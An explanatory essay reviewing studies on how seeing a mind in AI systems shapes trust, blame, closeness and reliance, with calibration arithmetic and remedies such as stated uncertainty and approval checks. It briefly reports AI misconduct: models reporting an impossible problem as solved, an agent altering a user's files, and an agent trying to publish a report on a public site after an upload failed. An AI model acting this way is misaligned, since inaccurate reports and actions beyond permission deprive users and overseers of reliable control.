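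More perceived agency can also reduce blame. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 Japanese participants played a game for money with a person, a small robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose whether to take more money or give it to their partner. If both were greedy, both lost money, and if both were generous, neither gained any. All three partners followed the same random mix of choices, and the researchers quoted a false average so that participants would earn less than they expected.

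Participants who saw more agency in the robot at the end were less likely to say it had caused their poor result, while those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible. Neither link appeared for the computer, which probably resembles a software agent more than a robot with a face does.

The result for agency seems to conflict with the 2007 finding that people think characters with more agency deserve more punishment. But the 2007 survey asked people to suppose that both characters had caused a death, so they didn't have to work out who was at fault. In the game, the cause was unclear, and Kawai and colleagues reason that a player may find it hard to believe that an intelligent robot made the mistake. If the same applies to AI agents, a user who sees a lot of agency in one might blame their own instructions when the cause of a failure is unclear, but blame the agent more when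 it is clearly at fault.

The women who had built companions often saw the agent's faults as separate from the agent itself. One was hurt when her agent forgot or misunderstood her, but she blamed the engineering and said, "He himself isn't like that." Another found that her agent had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, so she restricted it to reading files. Her response shows that a user can regard an agent as a partner and still take away its permissions.

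### Imagining an AI and living with one

Participants read that they have known Emma for a year, but they haven't actually had that experience. Caviola points out that people are bad at predicting their own emotional reactions and may fail to imagine a machine without any robotic traits. They might rate Emma low today but feel quite differently after months of working with her.

Stated beliefs can also be a poor guide to behaviour. For example, people gave up money to avoid harming an AI that they thought almost certainly couldn't suffer. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites earlier research in which most indirect signs that people saw a mind in a robot did not match what they said when asked. Having people read a scenario and then fill in a rating scale measures only what they say.

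People's answers also depend on how researchers describe future AI. Caviola contrasts Emma's low ratings with a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which the American public's median estimate of the chance that AI would have subjective experience was 50% by 2050 and 90% by the end of the century. The questions differ, since people can expect that some machine will eventually have experiences and still doubt that a particular one does. But people who think machines with feelings are likely in general may also become more sceptical when they imagine one as a colleague.

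Using a real system could lower ratings as well as raise them. Real systems can misunderstand a question, which Emma never does, or get stuck on a login page, which Corion never does. Feng and colleagues interviewed one woman who put her self-built system aside for a while, partly because it no longer resembled the personality she had known, and another who used her agent less after it kept choosing the wrong tools.

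## Does seeing a mind in a system make people rely on it more?

Writers on AI ethics often worry that people who see a mind in a chatbot will trust it too much. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 ethically oriented studies of chatbots built on language models in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*. They found that this literature mostly treats anthropomorphism as a risk and that overreliance is a recurring concern. They also found little empirical work that connects effects on users with concrete guidance for designers.

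Part of the difficulty is that "trust" can mean a feeling, a belief or a way of behaving. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deduction may feel comfortable with it and believe that it gets about 80% of tax questions right, but still look up the rule before filing. They trust the chatbot in the first two senses, but they would be relying on it only if they filed without checking. Trust becomes overtrust when the belief or the reliance goes beyond what the system's success rate justifies. A questionnaire that only measures how much people say they trust a chatbot can't show whether they overtrust it.

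The claim that anthropomorphism causes overtrust also combines several steps: a human-like feature leads people to see a mind in the system, which leads them to think it reliable, which leads them to follow it. Experiments have repeatedly supported the first step, for example with faces and friendly behaviour. The later steps are harder to test because researchers can control participants' beliefs about a chatbot's mind less directly than they can control its features, such as its voice.

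### Advice on country populations

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports an experiment that measured how much mind people attributed to an AI system and how much those same people relied on it. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, who had earlier surveyed Americans about consciousness in ChatGPT, ran the experiment with the philosopher Jonathan Birch in the summer of 2024. They registered their main analyses in advance, and the final sample was 410 American adults after exclusions.

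In each of 40 rounds, participants answered a question such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. They then saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and were asked whether they wanted to change their own. The answers actually came from people in an earlier study, which let the researchers control the accuracy and format of the advice. They measured reliance by how often participants switched when the advice contradicted them. This happened in about 39% of rounds, and participants switched in 58% of those.

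Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 mental states, either before or after the advice task. The 20 ratings formed two groups that closely resemble agency and experience. The first group, intelligence, included reasoning, planning and memory, and its ratings averaged 59. The second, experience, included fear, guilt and happiness, and its ratings averaged 12.

People took ChatGPT's advice more often if they attributed more intelligence to it, and less often if they attributed more experience, or capacity to feel, to it. Among those who attributed almost no experience to ChatGPT, an intelligence rating 10 points higher went with taking its advice about 3 percentage points more often. For someone who gave it an average intelligence rating, the same model implies that an experience rating 10 points higher went with taking its advice roughly 1 to 7 percentage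 points less often, and the published figures are too rounded to narrow that range. The published coefficient for experience is larger, at about 10 percentage points, because it applies to people who saw almost no intelligence in ChatGPT, and few participants did. Colombatto and colleagues describe the link with intelligence as strong and the one with experience as weakly negative.

Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness had a slight negative correlation with taking its advice (−0.10), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (correlation 0.25). A survey of trust alone would therefore have supported the usual worry that people rely on a system more when they see a mind in it.

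The experiment can't show that attributing intelligence to ChatGPT causes people to take its advice, because the researchers measured participants' beliefs and did not change them. Having often been helped by ChatGPT might lead someone both to rate it as intelligent and to accept its advice. Accepting advice could also raise the ratings, although participants gave ChatGPT about the same intelligence ratings whether they did the advice task first or second. As with other ratings of agency, high ratings for "knowing" or "memory" may also show only that someone expects ChatGPT to have the population figures.

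The task also cannot show overreliance, because the advice was about as accurate as participants' own first answers (62.5% versus 62.7%). Each question had two possible answers, so when a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Switching to the advice was therefore about as likely to help participants as to hurt them, on average, compared with keeping their first answer. Their final answers were right 63.1% of the time, not a significant improvement.

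### Making the system more human-like

Experiments that vary the system avoid some of these problems because they randomly assign people to different versions. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

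The voice made the system seem slightly more human-like, by less than a point on a scale with a maximum of 25. It also led people to rate the answers as more accurate, even though both groups received identical answers. This is fairly direct evidence that a social cue can inflate beliefs about reliability. But the voice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, or on whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. Cohn and colleagues later compared four generations and found that the voice raised perceived accuracy consistently across all of them.

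First-person wording did not make the system seem more human-like. When the system used "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the medication answers sound like they came from an expert, but made the career answers sound like somebody's opinion.

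The same study found that people who gave the system higher anthropomorphism scores considered it more trustworthy. Part of that correlation comes from how anthropomorphism was measured, because competence was one of the five qualities in the score. People who thought the system was good at answering questions would have tended to rate it higher on both anthropomorphism and trustworthiness.

The chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues separates human-likeness from trust more clearly. One group met chatbots that varied in warmth and competence, and another group of 57 people met chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. When the chatbot showed that it understood a user's state of mind (cognitive empathy), ratings of both human-likeness and trust rose. When it seemed to share the user's feelings (affective empathy), ratings of human-likeness rose but trust did not change significantly.

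The largest of these experiments, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), also measured behaviour. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, a casual style and varying response times. It also expressed warmth and empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and stuck to the facts. Afterwards, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real incentives.

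People rated the most human-like version about 0.4 higher on a five-point scale of human-likeness, and they sent it more messages. But they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation.

The table compares the results of these three studies, including those for warmth and competence.

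| Change to the system | Seemed more human-like? | Higher ratings of trust or accuracy? | Trusted more in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice | Yes | Accuracy, but not overall trustworthiness | Not measured |
| "I" instead of "the system" | No | Depended on the topic | Not measured |
| Human-like design and sociable manner | Yes | No | No |
| More warmth | Yes | Yes, by about half a point out of 7 | Not measured |
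| More affective empathy | Yes | No | Not measured |
| More competence | No | Yes, by about two points out of 7 | Not measured |

Neither affective empathy nor the sociable version of GPT-4o raised trust, which suggests that seeming human is not enough to win it. Competence raised trust far more than warmth did. But seeming human is not quite the same as seeming to have a mind. Participants did not rate the human-like version of GPT-4o higher for intelligence, competence or consciousness, so the experiment can't show what would happen if people saw more of any of these in a system. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because participants' judgments of the AI's competence did too.

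The points game also tests a particular kind of trust, the expectation that a partner will be fair. Relying on a chatbot's answer about a drug dose depends instead on expecting the answer to be correct. Someone could entrust the same number of points to both versions but check one version's answers less carefully.

Warmth may raise trust on its own. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people watched videos of a robot advising a player in a shell game, where the player tracks a hidden object. They trusted a warm robot more, and making it more human-like did not change the size of that effect. But the researchers used the same robot in both cases, so the difference in human-likeness may have been too small to matter. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which warmth earned more trust than competence when a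 chatbot was human-like, while competence earned more when it was machine-like. People may expect a human-like chatbot to be friendly and a machine-like one to be good at its job.

### Averages over many studies

Pooled results are more favourable to the claim. *Talking body* describes a meta-analysis of 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, in which human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect (by the usual convention, about half a standard deviation) on how much people trusted robots. Another meta-analysis, of 108 samples and about 11,000 people, found a positive effect on trust in robots, chatbots and other AI that provide services.

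An average of this kind can combine very different results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers five studies of anthropomorphism. Four were experiments, and several found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. In one, presenting an adviser as human-like affected whether people took its advice only after the researchers adjusted for how competent it seemed. The fifth study asked people about voice assistants they already used, and those who saw their assistant as more human-like had more faith in its integrity. One would expect this pattern if people who like an assistant both trust it and describe it in human terms, whatever its design.

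Culture may account for some of the variation. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of correlations from 40 publications on chatbots, found a stronger link between anthropomorphism and trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, however, Japanese participants said they trusted GPT-4o less when it had a name and a casual style, while Brazilians said they trusted the more human-like versions more. Both results could be true, because Japanese users who happen to see a chatbot as human-like may trust it more than other Japanese users do, even if deliberate attempts to make it human-like put many of them off. The national differences in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study are tentative, since each version had only about 100 participants per country.

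The way researchers measure trust probably matters too. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work in which human-likeness affected people's stated trust more than their behaviour, which depended more on the accuracy of the advice. Robots and cars may also differ from text chatbots. In one experiment that Cohn and colleagues describe, people trusted a self-driving car more when it was called Iris and spoke in a recorded human voice than when it had no voice. A passenger may have little else to judge the car by, whereas a chatbot's user can read the answer and consider whether it makes sense.

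### Forgiving a robot's mistakes

Seeing feelings in a machine may matter more after it has made a mistake. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 Americans worked online with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot picked ten boxes, one at a time, and participants checked each box's serial number before it went onto a truck. In four of the five groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times. It then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or said nothing, depending on the group. In the fifth, it made no mistakes.

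After a short training session, participants rated the robot's capacity to feel and its capacity to act on intentions. During the task, they rated their trust in it before and after each mistake. The table shows how many points more favourable the change in trust was for each additional point participants had given the robot's capacity to feel.

| What the robot did after a mistake | Points of trust per point of attributed experience |
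|---|---|
| Apologised | 0.44 |
| Denied it | 0.32 |
| Said nothing | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Promised to do better | −0.01 (not significant) |

Apologies therefore worked better on people who thought the robot could feel, presumably because an apology means little from something that can't be sorry. Esterwood and Robert draw the same conclusion about denials, but the evidence for it is weaker, because the figure for denials was not significantly different from those for silence and promises. Seeing more agency in the robot made no difference to how well any of the responses worked, including promises, which one might expect to depend on whether the robot seems to have intentions.

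The study randomly assigned which response each person heard, but not how much feeling they saw in the robot. People who readily see feelings in a robot may also be more forgiving, or more easily moved by an apology from anyone. The study also measured the outcome with a rating, so it does not show whether people who forgave the robot checked its boxes less carefully. Doing so would have been a mistake, because the apology did not change the robot's error rate. Esterwood and Robert warn that a successful apology from a robot that can't improve may lead people to trust it when they should not.

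Other research suggests that human-like features can also protect trust without an apology. *Talking body* cites an experiment in which a "smiling" voice maintained people's trust even when there was evidence that the machine did not deserve it. Colombatto and colleagues cite another in which people who saw an agent make errors lost trust in it more slowly if it was human-like. These results come closest to the usual fear about anthropomorphism, because trust persisted despite evidence of failure. But they concern a voice or a human-like design, and people might keep trusting a pleasant voice without attributing any feelings to the machine.

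In the country task, participants took slightly more of the contradictory advice in the last 20 rounds (60%) than in the first 20 (57%), although more than a third of all the advice was wrong. This is weak evidence about whether they forgave the errors, because they got no feedback on which advice was wrong. Participants who received more accurate advice also did not attribute more intelligence to ChatGPT, as one would expect if they couldn't tell how accurate the advice was.

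### Feeling close to a system

People can also depend on a system for comfort or company, which is different from relying on its answers. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants who used social AI apps such as Replika more often attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice less often. The researchers suggest that people may see a system with emotions as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. They add that the capacity for emotion might make people more willing to take a system's advice about relationships or mental health.

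A small experiment suggests that attributing feelings to an AI does matter more for closeness. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Jaime Banks and Zhixin Li recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum to talk to a Replika companion called Jackie for 15 minutes. Half first read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and half that it had neither. Those who read that Jackie had a mind rated it higher as something they could bond and feel in step with (p = 0.04), but not as something that could inspire or improve them. Both groups' average ratings for bonding were well below the middle of the scale.

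Participants' beliefs about AI in general before the conversation showed a similar division. Those who attributed more experience to AI saw more potential for a bond with Jackie, while those who attributed more agency to AI saw more potential for self-improvement. These are correlations, and the two kinds of companionship were closely related. The descriptions also may not have worked as intended, since the groups did not differ in what they wrote about the AI after reading them. Still, the results suggest that attributing feelings to an AI, which was associated with taking less advice from ChatGPT, can make it more attractive as a companion.

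People do not always feel closer to an AI that talks more about its feelings. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 university students complete a short, scripted session with an AI counsellor. The counsellor looked either human-like or machine-like, and disclosed nothing, a little, or a lot about its own feelings and life. Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little, and less close when it disclosed deep emotions. Trust followed the same general pattern. Ratings of the human-like counsellor generally rose as it disclosed more.

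Deep disclosure also made the machine-like counsellor seem less human than slight disclosure did, which statistically accounted for part of the fall in closeness and trust. A designer who adds more talk about feelings to win people's trust could therefore reduce it. Closeness and trust rose and fell together in this experiment, but trusting a counsellor may largely mean feeling safe enough to confide in it. The students did not have to decide whether to act on factual advice.

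People's beliefs about who is replying also affect how close they feel. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which 492 people took part in text conversations designed to build closeness quickly. In emotionally engaging conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. The label may have changed several beliefs at once, such as whether the partner could feel anything, had lived through what it described, or would remember the conversation.

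## How can trust in an AI agent be matched to what it can do?

Someone who finds an AI agent clever or likeable still needs a good estimate of how often it pays invoices correctly before deciding whether to let it pay a supplier unchecked. Engineers faced the same problem with autopilots and factory controls long before language models. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines three ways in which trust can fit a machine well or badly.

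Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so someone whose trust has poor resolution trusts a mediocre system and an excellent one almost equally. Specificity is how narrowly trust is limited to a particular function or situation, as when a driver trusts cruise control on a dry motorway but not on ice. Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse when they reject help it could have given.

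### Expecting 75% from everything

Suppose a bookkeeper expects any AI system to get 75% of her invoices right, and she uses two of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Success she expects | Actual success | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 75% | 55% | 20 points too high |
| Second system | 75% | 90% | 15 points too low |

She overtrusts the first system and undertrusts the second. Her average expectation is close to the two systems' combined success rate of 72.5%, but her trust has no resolution. If she accepts unchecked work from any system she expects to be right at least 70% of the time, 45 of every 100 invoices from the first system will go through with errors, which is misuse. If she requires 80%, she will check everything from both systems, and 90 of every 100 checks on the second will find nothing wrong.

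Researchers often measure the fit between confidence and accuracy with two statistics. To calculate the expected calibration error, they group answers by how confident people were, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its number of answers. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 when every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

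If the bookkeeper gives each system 100 invoices, her calibration error is only 2.5 points, because all her estimates fall into one group, but her AUC is 0.5. A researcher who reported only the calibration error would conclude that her trust was excellent.

### Ten steps at 95%

A job with many steps can fail at any of them. If an agent gets each of ten independent steps right 95% of the time, it gets the whole job right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

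| Steps in the job | Whole job right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

To finish ten steps correctly 95% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at each one about 99.5% of the time.

The steps in a real job are seldom independent. If an agent fails mostly on jobs it misunderstood from the start, its errors are concentrated in those few jobs and it completes more of the others without error. An agent with a 95% success rate at each of ten steps can complete anywhere from 50% of jobs, when no job ever contains more than one error, to 95%, when the errors always occur together. An agent that tests its own work and fixes its mistakes can also do better than its first attempts suggest.

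A user who follows the work is unlikely to notice any of this. On average, nine and a half of the ten steps go well, and the agent may describe a failed step as confidently as the others. A progress report with ten items that each sound 95% certain makes the whole job sound 95% certain, although the chance that all ten are right is lower.

### Good at one job, bad at the next

Someone who has a single overall impression of an agent, such as that it is bright, in effect expects the same competence from it on every task. This works fairly well with human colleagues, because a person who can do a hard task can usually do easier, related ones, but the abilities of AI agents are much less even.

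OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how well coding agents perform inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that from August to mid-October its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Someone who expected the agents to write serving code as reliably as they monitor training runs would overtrust them by 54 percentage points. Expecting the midpoint of 52% for both tasks would be 27 points too low for monitoring and 27 points too high for serving code.

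The right level of trust also changes quickly. In March, the agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. A researcher who still expected the March success rate in October would have underestimated the agents by 23 percentage points. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so better agents may not explain the whole rise. Any success rate from real use has this limitation, because it depends on which tasks people choose to delegate as well as on the agent.

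Even within one kind of task, a single success can make a model seem more reliable than it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

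Much of that drop comes from compounding again, since even four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. The questions were also harder for models than typical easy questions, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, so someone who uses an agent only for text would see fewer of these errors. Still, a user who sees a model count the mugs correctly will naturally assume that it can count mugs reliably.

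Two models can also perform similarly on one try but differ a good deal over several. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set on all three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 that consistently. The margins of error for their first-run scores overlapped, so a customer who tried each model once could easily have rated them equal.

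### Inferring one ability from another

People cannot watch an agent attempt everything they might ask of it, so they generalise from the few results they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and mathematics to puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

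For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so they don't generalise from every success. Whether they would revise was fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the judgments, predicted it from the two questions and whether the first answer was right, with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.60 when the prediction used only whether the first answer was right. The average predicted probability of revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, the model predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colour would barely affect what people expected in chemistry, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to affect it.

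It is sensible to expect a person who answers one question correctly to do well on a related one, but this approach misled participants about Llama-2, a model from Meta. The model worked out where one player ended up after several swaps in a soccer puzzle but failed an almost identically worded puzzle. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, then misjudged which of two characters had done something clearly wrong. People who saw the right answer became more confident about the related question, which the model then got wrong.

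A stronger model can therefore serve its users worse than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only the arithmetic questions, so it gets 100 right and none wrong. The second model seems good at mathematics, so the user gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

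If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right answer does good, the stronger model is still worth more to the user, at 150 compared with 100. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user ends up at −800 with the stronger model and 100 with the weaker one. The stronger model answered every question that the weaker one could, and its total was lower only because the user trusted it on questions it got wrong.

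Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored each model by how well people's expectations matched its answers, giving credit for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones. Doubt about wrong answers counts for more when users need to be surer before they rely on a model. If they need to be at least 99% sure, it counts 99 times as much as confidence in right answers. Higher scores in the table are better, and Alpaca is a much smaller model than the other two.

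| Confidence the user needs | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models for relaxed users but worst for the strictest. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers, but people were slightly less likely to expect them.

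These data do show a reversal, but it is small, and GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% threshold. The expectations in this part also came from BERT's predictions, each based on a single earlier answer, rather than from people who had used GPT-4 for months. The calculus example shows why stronger models could be more dangerous in high-stakes work, but these scores are weaker evidence of how much more dangerous they are.

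### Telling a right answer from a wrong one

Users are also poor at judging each answer as it arrives, which would otherwise spare them from having to generalise. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users normally don't see.

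The table gives the AUC for each, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models contained information that separates them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This overestimate is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right, which left a lot of room for overconfidence.

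In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Length may account for some of the trust that writers on AI ethics attribute to human-likeness, because a long, orderly explanation sounds as if it came from somebody who knows the subject.

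Later models get far more questions right, but what they report can still differ from what they have worked out. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* found that models can notice that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. The strongest models also still fail in ways that are hard to predict from their successes. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a leading model's failure looks absurd given what else it can do, and their paper contrasts such failures with AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

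### Approving without looking

People often decide whether to rely on an agent by clicking a button. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a user who faces 97 harmless commands and 3 bad ones should approve 97%. A better test uses a command that everyone should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task, and partway through each session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

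The decline looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached a fiftieth request may have been people who clicked faster from the start. They were also working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so real developers might look more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing the requests with an automated check that had blocked 89% of the same commands.

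Months of practice seem to change how people supervise an agent, not only how much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

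This could mean that users are becoming better calibrated as they learn which jobs they can leave alone, but it could equally be habit. The data don't show whether users granted automatic approval on the jobs that Claude Code does best, and people who last 750 sessions are presumably those for whom it worked well from the start. Some permissions also look too broad to be closely matched to the task. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

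None of these studies measured how much mind users attributed to Claude Code. People click through cookie notices without thinking they are intelligent, so approving an agent's action without checking it is poor evidence that the user trusted the agent because it seemed to have a mind.

### Remedies

Having the AI state its uncertainty has the best experimental support. Steyvers and colleagues took the answers from their second experiment and kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In those cases, readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the model's own confidence still separated them better. Because the researchers selected these cases afterwards, the result simulates a well-designed assistant and is not a trial of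 one.

However, better-calibrated readers did not give more accurate answers, because most lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning helps someone who can act on it, for example by asking an accountant or delaying a payment. It is also unclear how well the method carries over to agents. If an agent reports that it is "somewhat sure" about each of ten steps, the user still has to work out how likely the whole task is to succeed.

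The most direct way to match trust to a particular kind of task is a record of how often the agent has succeeded at it. For agents, the record can cover whole jobs, so users don't need to multiply the success rates of individual steps. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers are one such record. None of the studies here tested whether showing users these records changes what they rely on, so the case for doing so rests mostly on logic.

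Records also need to cover more jobs than one might expect. If an agent has succeeded at 15 of 20 similar jobs, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%, which would hardly help the bookkeeper tell her two systems apart. After 75 successes in 100 jobs, the range is still about 66% to 82%, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The evidence for plainer personas is weaker than the worry about human-like design suggests. For example, making GPT-4o more human-like did not lead people to entrust more points to it. Removing an agent's name and friendly tone might therefore barely change how much people rely on it. There is better evidence for cutting padding from the agent's explanations, because longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors.

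Approval requests work badly when there are many of them, and a rough calculation shows why they make sense mainly for actions where mistakes are serious. Suppose an agent gets an action wrong 10% of the time and a check takes five minutes. If an error takes half an hour to fix, each unchecked action adds three minutes of repair time on average, so even a perfect check isn't worth making. If an error takes ten hours, the average is an hour, and a perfect check is well worth making. But a person who catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, saves about eight minutes of repair time per check, and a person who catches 5% saves three minutes, less than the check takes.

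Fewer requests for approval might keep people more alert. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, but only 3% of individual commands. They probably reject many of those plans because they want a different approach, not because they see a danger. Fewer requests wouldn't be enough alone, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

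An automated check can handle routine cases and leave the few that matter to a person. In one internal case that Anthropic describes, an upload failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked it and asked the user what to do. No one could anticipate that kind of failure from a success rate. The automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

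User education has the least evidence behind it. In Chen and colleagues' study, a video on how language models work didn't reduce attribution of mind, and the study didn't measure reliance. Showing people an AI's failures may work better than explaining how it works, since in Vafa and colleagues' data a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change what people expected. For example, a company could have new staff predict which of 30 past jobs its agent got wrong, then show them the results. That would train resolution as well as caution, because staff would also learn which jobs they had wrongly doubted.

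### If plainness costs comfort

Designers can object that a less human-like agent would be harder and less pleasant to use. People sent more messages to the most human-like version of GPT-4o, and the #Keep4o protesters valued its manner. Making an agent less human-like to prevent misuse could also lead to disuse, because someone who finds it cold may stop giving it jobs that it does well.

The better-supported ways to match trust to an agent's ability mostly don't require changing its personality. An agent can keep its name and its jokes and still state that it is unsure about the tax on one invoice, or show that it got 31 of its last 40 similar invoices right. If human-likeness has little effect on reliance, as the experiment with GPT-4o suggests, then removing it would make the agent somewhat less comfortable to use and do little to calibrate users' trust.

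This reply is less convincing for voice and warmth, which did raise some ratings of accuracy or trust. Before giving a warm voice to an agent that handles money, a developer could test whether people check its payments less often when the voice is on. Users of a companion app may mostly want comfort, and a little unearned confidence in it does limited harm while they are only talking about their day. That confidence can do more harm once the app answers questions about medication or gets access to a bank account.
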